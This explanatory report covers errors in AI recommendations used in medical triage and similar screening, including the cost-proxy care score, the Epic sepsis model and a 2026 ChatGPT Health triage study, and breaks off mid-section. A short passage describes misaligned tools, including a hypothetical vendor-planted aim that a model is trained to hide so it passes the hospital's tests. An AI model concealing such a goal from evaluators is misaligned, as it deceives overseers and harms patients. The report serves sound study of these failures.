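# Relying on AI recommendations in medical triage, hiring, credit and security screening when the errors are hard to detect

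## Random, systematic and misaligned errors in AI advice

Hospitals, employers, lenders and security staff use AI systems to help decide which patient to see first, which applicant to interview, which loan to refuse and which bag to open. The system takes in data about a case and returns a recommendation, meaning a score, ranking, flag or piece of advice that a person or institution may accept or reject. Some of these systems are statistical models that turn a few dozen measurements into a risk score. Others are language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn from text and answer in words. All of them make errors, and people in these settings often cannot see the errors when they act on the advice.

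### How a recommendation enters a decision

One common use of AI advice is to rank a queue. In an emergency department, a score sorts the list of waiting patients, and staff work down from the top. The patient at the bottom is harmed by the wait, even though nobody refuses her care.

Software can also filter cases before any person looks. An employer with 2,000 applications may have its recruiters read only the 100 that the software puts forward, so no one sees the applications it wrongly rejects. Elsewhere, the system advises a professional who examines the same case, as when a radiologist reads a scan with the software's suggestion beside it. The professional then has a real chance to catch an error, though probably a smaller one than it seems. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), argues that suggestions and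 pre-filtered options steer the person who formally decides. It borrows the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that a human signs but the system has in effect made, and it advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system to treat it as if it ran on its own. Part of the reason people are steered this way is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag.

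### Why the errors stay hidden

Often the outcome that would expose an error comes late or never. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Ground(less) Truth* that an institution sees only what followed from the action it took. A lender that refuses an applicant does not learn whether he would have repaid. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* gives a medical example, the judgment that one treatment will probably work better than another. Nobody can check that judgment, because nobody sees how the same patient would have done on the other treatment.

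A model can remain accurate even when acting on its predictions harms people. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to dying patients. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth and treats only the patients with the better outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre withholds treatment from the people it would have helped. They die sooner, and the survival gap between patients with fast-growing and slow-growing tumours widens. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors at least as well as before, so anyone judging the deployment by the model's accuracy would call it a success.

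The reviewer may also know less than the system, or feel that she does. According to the EDPS, operators who face complex or specialised data tend to think themselves unqualified to object, and some fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later proves right. But the reviewer and the system may each have information the other lacks. Guerdan and colleagues note that a physician may have a test result from ten minutes ago that the model never receives, while the model may use records that the physician has no time to read. So when they disagree, no one can tell from the disagreement alone which is wrong.

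A system can do well on average but badly on one kind of case, and a summary figure will not show this.

### Three tools with the same sensitivity

Suppose three triage tools each assess the same 1,000 patients, who fall into two groups of 500. In each group, 50 patients need urgent care. Each tool flags 80 of the 100 urgent patients, so its sensitivity, the share of cases needing action that it flags, is 80%. Each also flags 90 of the other 900 patients, so its false positive rate, the share of cases not needing action that it flags, is 10%. A hospital that compared the tools only on these two numbers would have no reason to prefer any of them.

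What separates them is whom they miss. Tool A misses 20 urgent patients at random. Tool B misses 20 from one group and none from the other. Tool C misses the 20 whose treatment costs the hospital most. If cost has nothing to do with group, the sensitivities come out like this:

| Urgent patients | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| The 50 in group 1 | about 80% | 60% | about 80% |
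| The 50 in group 2 | about 80% | 100% | about 80% |
| The 20 costliest | about 80% | about 80% | 0% |
| The other 80 | about 80% | about 80% | 100% |

Tool A's misses are noise, which is error that varies unpredictably from case to case without favouring any direction or group. Tools B and C have a systematic bias, which is error that recurs in the same direction for an identifiable kind of case.

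When the output is a number, *Precision in the Face of Noise*, which applies the vocabulary of Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein to cancer radiotherapy, gives the formula mean squared error = bias² + noise². If a risk score runs 3 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points around that average, its mean squared error is 9 + 16 = 25. Averaging 16 independent readings cuts the noise term from 16 to 1 and the total to 10, but no number of readings reduces the 9 that comes from bias.

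Many tools report a probability, and a hospital will want to know whether those probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. In an example from *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, if a tool puts a set of patients at a 10% risk of death, about 10% of them should die. A calibrated tool may still fail to tell patients apart. A score that put every one of the 1,000 patients at 10% would be perfectly calibrated but useless for sorting a queue. A tool can also be calibrated overall but not within a group, a danger that *Perioperative risk scores* raises for surgical risk models. For example, a variant of tool B might put the average risk at 14% in one group and 6% in the other. These average to the true overall rate of 10%, but both are wrong. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for a simple setting with one yes/no patient feature, that a model that is well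 calibrated both before and after doctors start to act on it has changed no outcomes, so it did not help them decide.

### What a second check can catch

Suppose a second checker also reviews every patient in the example, misses one urgent patient in five, as tool A does, and makes its errors independently of tool A's. The hospital treats a patient as urgent if either check raises a flag. The expected number of missed urgent patients then falls from 20 to 20 × 0.2 = 4, and sensitivity rises to 96%. But if the second check has the same 10% false positive rate, the expected number of false alarms rises from 90 to 171.

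By the same arithmetic, a checker whose errors were independent of tool B's would catch 16 of tool B's misses too. Such a checker is hard to find, and rerunning tool B or tool C does not provide one, because each would miss the same 20 patients again.

A rerun may not help with tool A either, because a deterministic model returns the same output whenever it gets the same input. Tool A's misses can be scattered over patients with no pattern and still fall on the same patients every time. "Random" can mean scatter across cases or variation between runs, and a rerun can help only with the second. *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* repeats a similar point from earlier work on human judgment, that two judges who each apply a fixed but different rule create noise in a court system even though neither judge is random.

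Language models' answers usually vary between runs because the models select words partly by chance. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much repetition helps. They collected 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each of a set of hard science questions and averaged them in batches of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to batch size, but bias did not change. They also found that variance accounts for a larger share of a model's error the longer it reasons or acts, and that on easy questions larger models make more repeatable errors. Rerunning a model therefore probably helps most on long, difficult tasks and is least likely to help with quick judgments on routine cases.

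*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports the same split for rough numerical estimates. When a model answers the same question twice, the two answers vary independently around its average answer, and both include any error in that average.

Asking a different model helps less than one would hope, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on some 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. The problem is worst when one model grades another, because the grader accepts wrong answers that it would have given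 itself.

Combining the answers of many models has the same limitation. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting did not always select the correct answer. In the estimation study, averaging 15 models would have reduced their bias almost fourfold if their biases had been independent, but on two of the question sets it reduced bias by 4% or less.

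These percentages come from exam questions and guessed quantities, so they should not be applied to a hospital. The example relies only on the direction of the effect. If a second tool repeats half of tool A's misses, both tools miss 10 urgent patients instead of 4, and a hospital that assumed the tools' errors were independent would not know that.

### Finding the split that matters

The pattern in Tool B's errors is easy to detect once someone counts its misses by group, because sensitivity is 60% in one group and 100% in the other. If the misses were random, all 20 would fall in a single group less than once in five million tries.

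Real differences in performance between groups of cases are rarely this clear-cut, but they can be large. Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found performance gaps of up to 20% on clinically important subsets that did not show in the overall figures. Models tended to do worse on rare or subtle conditions, cases with unreliable labels, and cases where the model had learned to rely on a misleading cue.

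Tool C passes the test that exposes tool B. Its misses divide about evenly between the groups, so a fairness audit by group would not detect the problem. The pattern appears only when someone splits the patients by cost, and how serious it looks depends on where they split. Among urgent patients, sensitivity is 60% in the more expensive half, which looks like a weakness, but zero in the most expensive fifth. But the test data may not record cost. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) raises this issue in medical imaging, where clinically important failures do not always correspond to the patient details available to developers. *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022) adds that each subset must be large enough to give a meaningful result, and that identifying the subsets at risk takes extensive knowledge of how people will use the system.

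If the hospital split its patients by every available feature, it would find many patterns that are due to chance. If it divides the 100 urgent patients into two halves by an irrelevant feature, tool A's random misses will fall 13 to 7, or more unevenly, about one time in five, so around four of 20 such features will look suspicious. The hospital therefore needs either a reason to suspect cost in advance or a second batch of patients on which to test the suspicion.

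Simple clustering methods group similar cases without human labels, which can suggest where to look for errors. Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro had some success with these methods, but clustering can only group cases by what is in the data.

### The pattern of an error and its cause

Which cases an error falls on is its pattern. Why it falls there is another question, and the pattern alone seldom answers it.

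Three hypothetical hospitals' versions of tool C could miss exactly the same patients for different reasons. At Northside, expensive conditions are rare, and the training data held few examples of them. At Eastgate, the developers trained the tool to predict which patients doctors had sent to intensive care in past years, but those doctors had kept costly patients on the ordinary wards because money was short. At Westfield, a manager asked the vendor to reduce spending, and the vendor adjusted the tool to do it.

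Eastgate's developers used a proxy target, a measurable quantity that a system learns to predict in place of what the user cares about. Nearly every system in this field has one. Guerdan and colleagues give the examples of loan default as a proxy for creditworthiness and supervisors' ratings as a proxy for job performance. A proxy causes systematic errors only in cases where it diverges from what the user cares about.

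Misalignment is a gap between the aim a system's outputs serve and the aim its users have, whether it arose by accident or somebody planted it. By that definition, the tools at Eastgate and Westfield are misaligned. Northside's is not, because it serves the right aim but does it badly, like a thermometer that reads low. Hägele and colleagues at first use the term more broadly, treating all consistent error as a form of misalignment, but they later split bias into two parts. One is the distance between a model's behaviour and its training objective, which is the fault at Northside. The other is the distance between that objective and the one its makers intended, which is the fault at Eastgate.

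Nobody at Eastgate meant any harm, and an AI system can also be misaligned without intending harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. During training, getting the coin and going to that spot had earned the same reward, so the agent's record could not have shown which of the two it had learned to do.

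Careful engineering can also produce misaligned errors. Missing a case of pneumonia is far worse than a false alarm, so developers often penalise missed cases more heavily in training, say 99 to 1. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, tried this on chest X-rays. In every run, the model did worse, even by the weighted measure, than one they had trained without the weights and adjusted afterwards. They attribute this to the heavy penalty, which pushes all the predictions towards pneumonia and so leaves less to gain from learning to tell the sick from the healthy. They tested only two applications, so it is unclear how far the result extends.

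The cause of the errors determines the remedy. More examples of expensive conditions would probably fix Northside's tool. At Eastgate, more records from the same years would teach the model to reproduce the old rationing more exactly. Hägele and colleagues worry about this kind of error more generally, because as models become more capable, other sources of error shrink and a badly chosen objective accounts for most of the errors that remain. Westfield's problem comes from an instruction to a vendor, which no amount of patient data will reveal. If someone had planted the aim and trained the model to conceal it, the tool might perform well on the cases the hospital chose for its test.

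## Two hospital risk scores: one with the wrong target, one with weak predictions

Hospitals across the United States adopted two risk scores that later did badly in independent tests, for different reasons. The first ranked patients for extra care. It predicted their medical costs accurately, but the hospitals wanted to know who was sick. The second was meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but its warnings often came too late or not at all. Both cases are now historical, as the maker of the first score began work on a new target in 2019 and the maker of the second released a revised model in 2022.

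### How an accurate cost forecast under-selected Black patients

US health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems rely on commercial software to choose who gets them. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of them at a large academic hospital, comparing 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients using data from 2013 to 2015. Unusually for outsiders, the researchers had the tool's inputs, scores and training target, and could link them to medical records.

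The software took in a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race. It then predicted what the patient's care would cost the following year, and the hospital treated that prediction as a measure of need. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the programme, while those above the 55th were referred to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

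Annual spending on Black patients was $1,801 lower than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and $1,144 lower when the comparison held the specific illnesses constant. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of cover cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transport, work and childcare, to lower trust in the health system, and to doctors' perceptions of Black patients. Whatever the causes, a correct forecast of spending gives a Black patient a lower score than an equally sick White patient.

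A fairness audit that compared the score with its own target, cost, would have missed this, because the score was roughly calibrated for cost within each group. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

The bias appeared when the researchers compared the health of patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had worse hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. These measurements are a useful second check because the count of conditions includes only those a doctor has diagnosed. If Black patients see doctors less than they need to, the count probably understates how ill they are.

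Doctors reviewed every patient above the 55th percentile and could have corrected the ranking, but they corrected it very little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. If the hospital had chosen patients at random within each score band, at the same enrolment rates, the share would have been 18.3%. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

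### What changing the target achieved

The study's best-known result comes from a simulation in which removing the bias raised the share of Black patients above the automatic cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers replaced White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. No new model achieved the 46.5% figure, since the simulation used illnesses already on record, which a working model has to forecast.

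For a more realistic estimate, the researchers trained three models of their own that differed only in their target. All three used the same patients and method, and none used race. The table describes the patients each model placed in its top 3%, in data held back from training.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
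| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model that was best at finding expensive patients selected the fewest Black patients. As with the hypothetical tool at Eastgate, more data or a better algorithm would not have fixed this problem. Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group but made the model worse at predicting costs.

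The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own national data from about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced the target with an index that combined cost and health, and left the rest of the model unchanged, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

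There were reasons to choose cost as the target. The programmes exist partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used tools by how well they predicted cost. A count of illnesses is an imperfect target too, because a health system wants to know how much each patient would gain from the programme. Health systems assume that the sickest patients will gain most, but this may be wrong for some, such as those whose illness is too advanced for a nurse's help to change much.

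Researchers have since turned this lesson into a standard question. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) includes the question of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs, and gives the use of cost as an example. The question is harder to answer for a system already in use. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) notes that the field still has no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking whether deployed models produce biased results.

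### The Epic sepsis model at Michigan

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software to hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that calculated a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100 for each patient, several times an hour. Prompt antibiotics and fluids reduce deaths from sepsis, so a few hours' warning could save lives. Epic developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. By 2021, 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using it.

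*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) was the first independent validation of the Epic model. It covered 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). The main measure was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The Epic model reached 0.63, while Epic's documentation and its work with other health systems had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

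Michigan sent an alert when the score reached 6. At that threshold, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, so staff got about seven false alarms for every true one. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, giving it a sensitivity of 33%. Doctors already knew about most of the 843 cases it caught, since only 183 involved patients who had not received timely antibiotics.

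The two sets of figures differed partly because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic had identified it from billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes are imprecise and do not capture what matters to patients.

Epic disputed the findings. In Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, a spokesperson said the analysis had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before deployment, and that Michigan's threshold was low. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more cases. The AUROC does not depend on any threshold, so Michigan's choice cannot explain it. The point about tuning is stronger, since a model that suits one hospital may not suit another.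 Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later comparison of the original model across nine hospitals and more than 800,000 encounters. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

### Warnings that came after the doctors' suspicions

Even a correct alert is of little use if the doctor has already started treatment. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the original model on 77,582 Michigan hospital stays and varied the latest point in a stay at which a prediction still counted. The study treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician already suspected sepsis.

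| Predictions that counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any time before discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, one of those orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. Once the researchers removed all predictions made after such an order, the model did no better than chance. (An AUROC of 0.87 does not mean that the model identified 87% of high-risk patients, although Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* reported it that way.)

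The likely explanation is label leakage, which happens when a model's inputs contain traces of the answer. The original model used antibiotics as a predictor, and doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said that the model's data probably encoded clinicians' suspicion of sepsis unintentionally.

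Another explanation is that less data is available early in a stay. To separate the two explanations, Kamran and colleagues built a basic model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about orders. When they excluded predictions made after signs of treatment, its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47. So scarce data explains some of the drop in Epic's model, and reliance on clinicians' behaviour probably explains the rest. A separate study reported by EHRIntelligence also found that the score lagged behind clinicians, who had typically acted on a suspected infection 68 to 145 minutes before it reached the higher, more accurate alert thresholds.

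Epic replied in 2024 by citing patient outcomes. Its spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that hospitals using the model had published results showing 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner, with no increase in their use. Another study, which Kamran and colleagues cite, found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. These results do not necessarily conflict with the accuracy figures. A score that mostly reflects a doctor's existing suspicion could still speed up treatment if the alert also reaches a nurse or pharmacist who acts on it. The hospital would then have a better way to pass on suspicions, but it should not count on the score to find patients nobody yet suspects of having sepsis.

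### The revised model in 2025 and 2026

Unlike the original, Epic's 2022 version combines many decision trees, and hospitals can fine-tune it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 still used the original.

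They tested the revised model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, with data running to March 2025. It did better than the original at every site, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. Its AUROCs were still 0.80 to 0.90 when the test counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The original had failed on these early predictions at Michigan.

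The practical problems are smaller but still there. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so Michigan would have missed more patients if it had copied Emory's. The model is also unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. At Michigan these made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If none of them would have had a useful warning, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases there, not 60%.

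The model's measured performance also depends on whether evaluators score it once per stay or at every hour. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston while the model produced scores that clinicians did not see. Using one score per stay, they found an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. When they checked each hour's scores against whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

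Counting by stay makes the score look more accurate than it is. For a patient who develops sepsis, this method uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis usually leave within hours, so they have little time to set off an alert. Hospitals often silence repeat alerts to spare their staff, but an early false alarm could then silence a later, correct alert. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this silencing, the hourly AUROC fell to 0.53.

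Wong and colleagues also evaluated individual predictions and got better results, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 over a four-hour horizon. This is probably partly because their four sites had fine-tuned the model, whereas the Boston hospitals ran the general version. Tuttle and colleagues also cite a study of 35,076 emergency department encounters with an AUROC of 0.90, calculated per patient. Per-patient figures are a reasonable guide for a hospital that wants a daily watchlist, but the hourly figures are more relevant if it plans to interrupt nurses with alerts. None of these evaluations measured whether the revised model reduces deaths.

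### What local validation can expose

Clinicians would have had difficulty noticing either failure. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) observes that clinicians using the sepsis model see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge from these how the score performs across a population. A hospital can assess this by comparing the scores with what happened to its patients.

Michigan's researchers showed that the sepsis model was weak by choosing a definition of sepsis and comparing the model's scores with patients' medical records. They did not need to understand the formula. The remedy was also ordinary, a better model for the same task.

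The care-management score would have passed the same check if the hospital had compared predicted costs with actual costs. To find the fault, someone had to question the target and compare the score with a different outcome, such as chronic conditions or blood pressure. A hospital that validates a score locally should therefore choose the outcome based on the score's purpose rather than take it from the vendor's manual.

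The sepsis model has a target problem as well as weak predictions. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, the definition that many models use as their target. A model could predict every Sepsis-3 case an hour ahead, without error, and still be six hours late by these clinicians' standards. As Wong and colleagues applied it, Sepsis-3 also requires that someone ordered cultures and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised therefore does not count as a case, and if the model flags her, the evaluation records a false alarm.

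### When an alert changes the outcome

A score is easiest to validate before anyone acts on it, because afterwards the recorded outcomes depend partly on the score itself. A patient may get antibiotics because of an alert and recover before her organs begin to fail. She then never meets the definition of sepsis, so the alert that helped her is recorded as a false alarm. Such cases make a helpful model look less accurate, whereas the harmful model in van Amsterdam and colleagues' cancer-centre example kept its good accuracy figures.

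In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 would develop sepsis without early treatment. A model flags 200 patients, including 60 of the 100, so its sensitivity is 60% and 30% of its alerts are correct. If staff respond to the alerts and prevent sepsis in 30 of those 60 patients, the records will contain only 70 cases, 30 of them flagged. Sensitivity then appears to have fallen to 43%, and only 15% of alerts look correct. A hospital that watched these figures might switch the model off, even though they fell because its alerts helped staff prevent sepsis.

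Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. Staff who see one may order cultures and antibiotics for a patient with no infection. If her organs are failing for some other reason, those orders make her meet the definition of sepsis, and the false alarm is counted as a correct prediction. Suppose this happens to 30 of the 140 false alarms in the example. The records then show 100 cases, 60 of them flagged, just as they would if the alerts had changed nothing.

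Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have inflated their accuracy figures in this way. They find some reassurance in the recorded rate of sepsis, which did not change after the revised model went live. This is only partly reassuring because, as the example shows, prevented cases and extra diagnoses can cancel out. Alerts had also influenced the earlier rates, since all four health systems were already acting on alerts from the original model.

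The care-management study faced the same difficulty. If the programme had greatly improved its patients' health, they would have looked healthier than their scores implied, and nobody could have told whether good care or a bad score was the reason. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks to rule out such a large effect before they relied on the health data.

Running a model silently avoids the problem, but this is only possible while nobody needs its alerts. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions silently side by side, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts to care for patients.

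## Language models that judge how urgently a patient needs care

A language model asked to triage patients, or sort them by how urgently they need care, answers in words, and its answer can change with the wording of the question. The care-management and sepsis scores, by contrast, were numbers that a hospital could compare with its records. To measure a language model's errors, researchers therefore have to write test cases, choose the form of the answer and decide which answers count as wrong. In 2026, two research groups used the same 60 cases but made some of these choices differently. One reported that a chatbot had missed more than half of the emergencies, and the other reported that this figure depended heavily on the format of the test.

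### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, in January 2026. A team led from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York tested it that month and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature Medicine. The study was the first independent safety evaluation of the tool, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*.

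The researchers wrote 60 short case descriptions, or vignettes, two for each of 30 cases. One version described only symptoms and history, while the other added measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results. Three physicians used guidelines from 56 medical societies to set the correct level of urgency for each vignette. Half had a single correct level. The other half were borderline, and the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

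The team then varied four details: the patient's race, the patient's gender, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to care, such as having no insurance or transport. Each detail had two options, so every vignette had 16 variants, and the 60 vignettes produced 960 responses. On the vignettes with a single correct level, ChatGPT Health did worst at the two ends of the urgency scale.

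| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

ChatGPT Health was less accurate at the ends of the urgency scale than in the middle. The scale itself partly explains the direction of the errors at the ends, because advice about an emergency can only be wrong by understating the urgency. It doesn't explain the lower accuracy there, because random errors would normally reduce accuracy more in the middle, where advice can be wrong in both directions.

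### Two conditions behind the emergency rate

The study's best-known result, the 52% in the bottom row, is 33 errors in 64 responses. All 64 responses came from four vignettes about two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors.

The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with measurements, the patient's blood oxygen was low, peak airflow was well below its usual level, and carbon dioxide was starting to build up. Ramaswamy and colleagues read these as signs of impending respiratory failure, but ChatGPT Health often pointed out that the patient could still speak in full sentences and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

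The researchers also tested four emergencies with unmistakable signs: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Adding these to the other 64 emergency responses lowers the share of emergencies it missed from 52% to 17%. The two sets are worth reporting separately because people probably need advice most when the danger is not obvious. But neither figure estimates how often the tool misses emergencies in real life, because the researchers chose the cases rather than sampling them from actual users.

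The 64 responses also provide less information than responses about 64 different patients would. Sixteen variants of one asthma vignette show how consistently the chatbot handles that vignette, but they show little about how it handles other asthma attacks and nothing about how it handles a blocked artery.

ChatGPT Health gave the same kind of wrong answer on asthma 28 times out of 32, so a worried patient who asked again would probably have got the same advice. Its errors on ketoacidosis were less regular, with none in the 16 responses based on symptoms alone and five in the 16 that included laboratory results, even though those results met the diagnostic criteria for the condition. In its explanations, it sometimes cited the normal results, such as potassium, as reassuring. Each variant ran only once, so the data cannot separate the effect of the varied details from chance variation between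 runs.

### Played-down symptoms and suicide alerts

ChatGPT Health's advice on borderline cases shifted in 13.3% of responses when someone in the vignette played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% when no one did. Epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, describes the shift as being towards less urgent care and quotes an odds ratio of 11.7. The share of responses that shifted rose fourfold. The odds ratio is larger because it comes from a statistical model that compares responses within each case.

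These shifts were less harmful than one would expect from the odds ratio. Of the 480 responses to borderline cases, only three recommended less urgent care than the physicians considered acceptable, so nearly all of the 40 shifts left the patient with acceptable advice. In clear cases that needed care within 48 hours, playing down the symptoms had no significant effect. The advice was not urgent enough slightly less often with the reassuring remark (13.4%) than without it (17.9%).

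Race, gender and obstacles to care had no significant effect either, but the test was too small to rule out an effect. On the clear cases, for instance, the confidence interval for Black patients' relative odds of under-triage (advice that is not urgent enough) ran from about half to more than seven times.

Ramaswamy and colleagues separately tested the alert that directs users to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. They wrote seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, again in 16 variants, each with and without laboratory values and vital signs. The alert appeared in 41 of the 224 responses. For one patient who had identified a method of suicide, it appeared all 16 times when the message contained only symptoms and never when the message also included the measurements, which had no evident bearing on the danger.

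The alert was unreliable, but seven scenarios are too few to establish that it favours patients at lower risk. It appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) when the patient had identified a method and in 25 of 128 (20%) when the patient had not, and almost all of the 25 came from a single scenario. The senior author, Girish Nadkarni, made a stronger claim in Mount Sinai's announcement, calling the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk".

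### OpenAI's reply

An OpenAI spokesperson, Brianna Bower, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT for health questions and gave a misleading picture of its real-world performance. The company also told Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people had access to it while OpenAI worked on its safety.

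In its announcement, Mount Sinai put the tool's users at about 40 million a day. If access was limited, that number more likely describes everyone who asks ChatGPT about health, and fewer people would be exposed to the tool's errors.

The objection that the test was unlike a normal conversation is partly right. The researchers told the chatbot to rely only on the information in the message and to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first. Few patients would write that. But showing that a normal conversation would have corrected the asthma advice required a separate test.

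### The same cases in other formats

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the triage error came from the test. ChatGPT Health was unavailable in their region, so they tested general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google instead.

The researchers began with 17 cases of their own, which language models had drafted under a physician's direction. One described an asthma attack that called for emergency care. They gave this case to five models 25 times in each of two formats, with the same clinical content. One format required the model to choose a letter, and the other let it answer in its own words.

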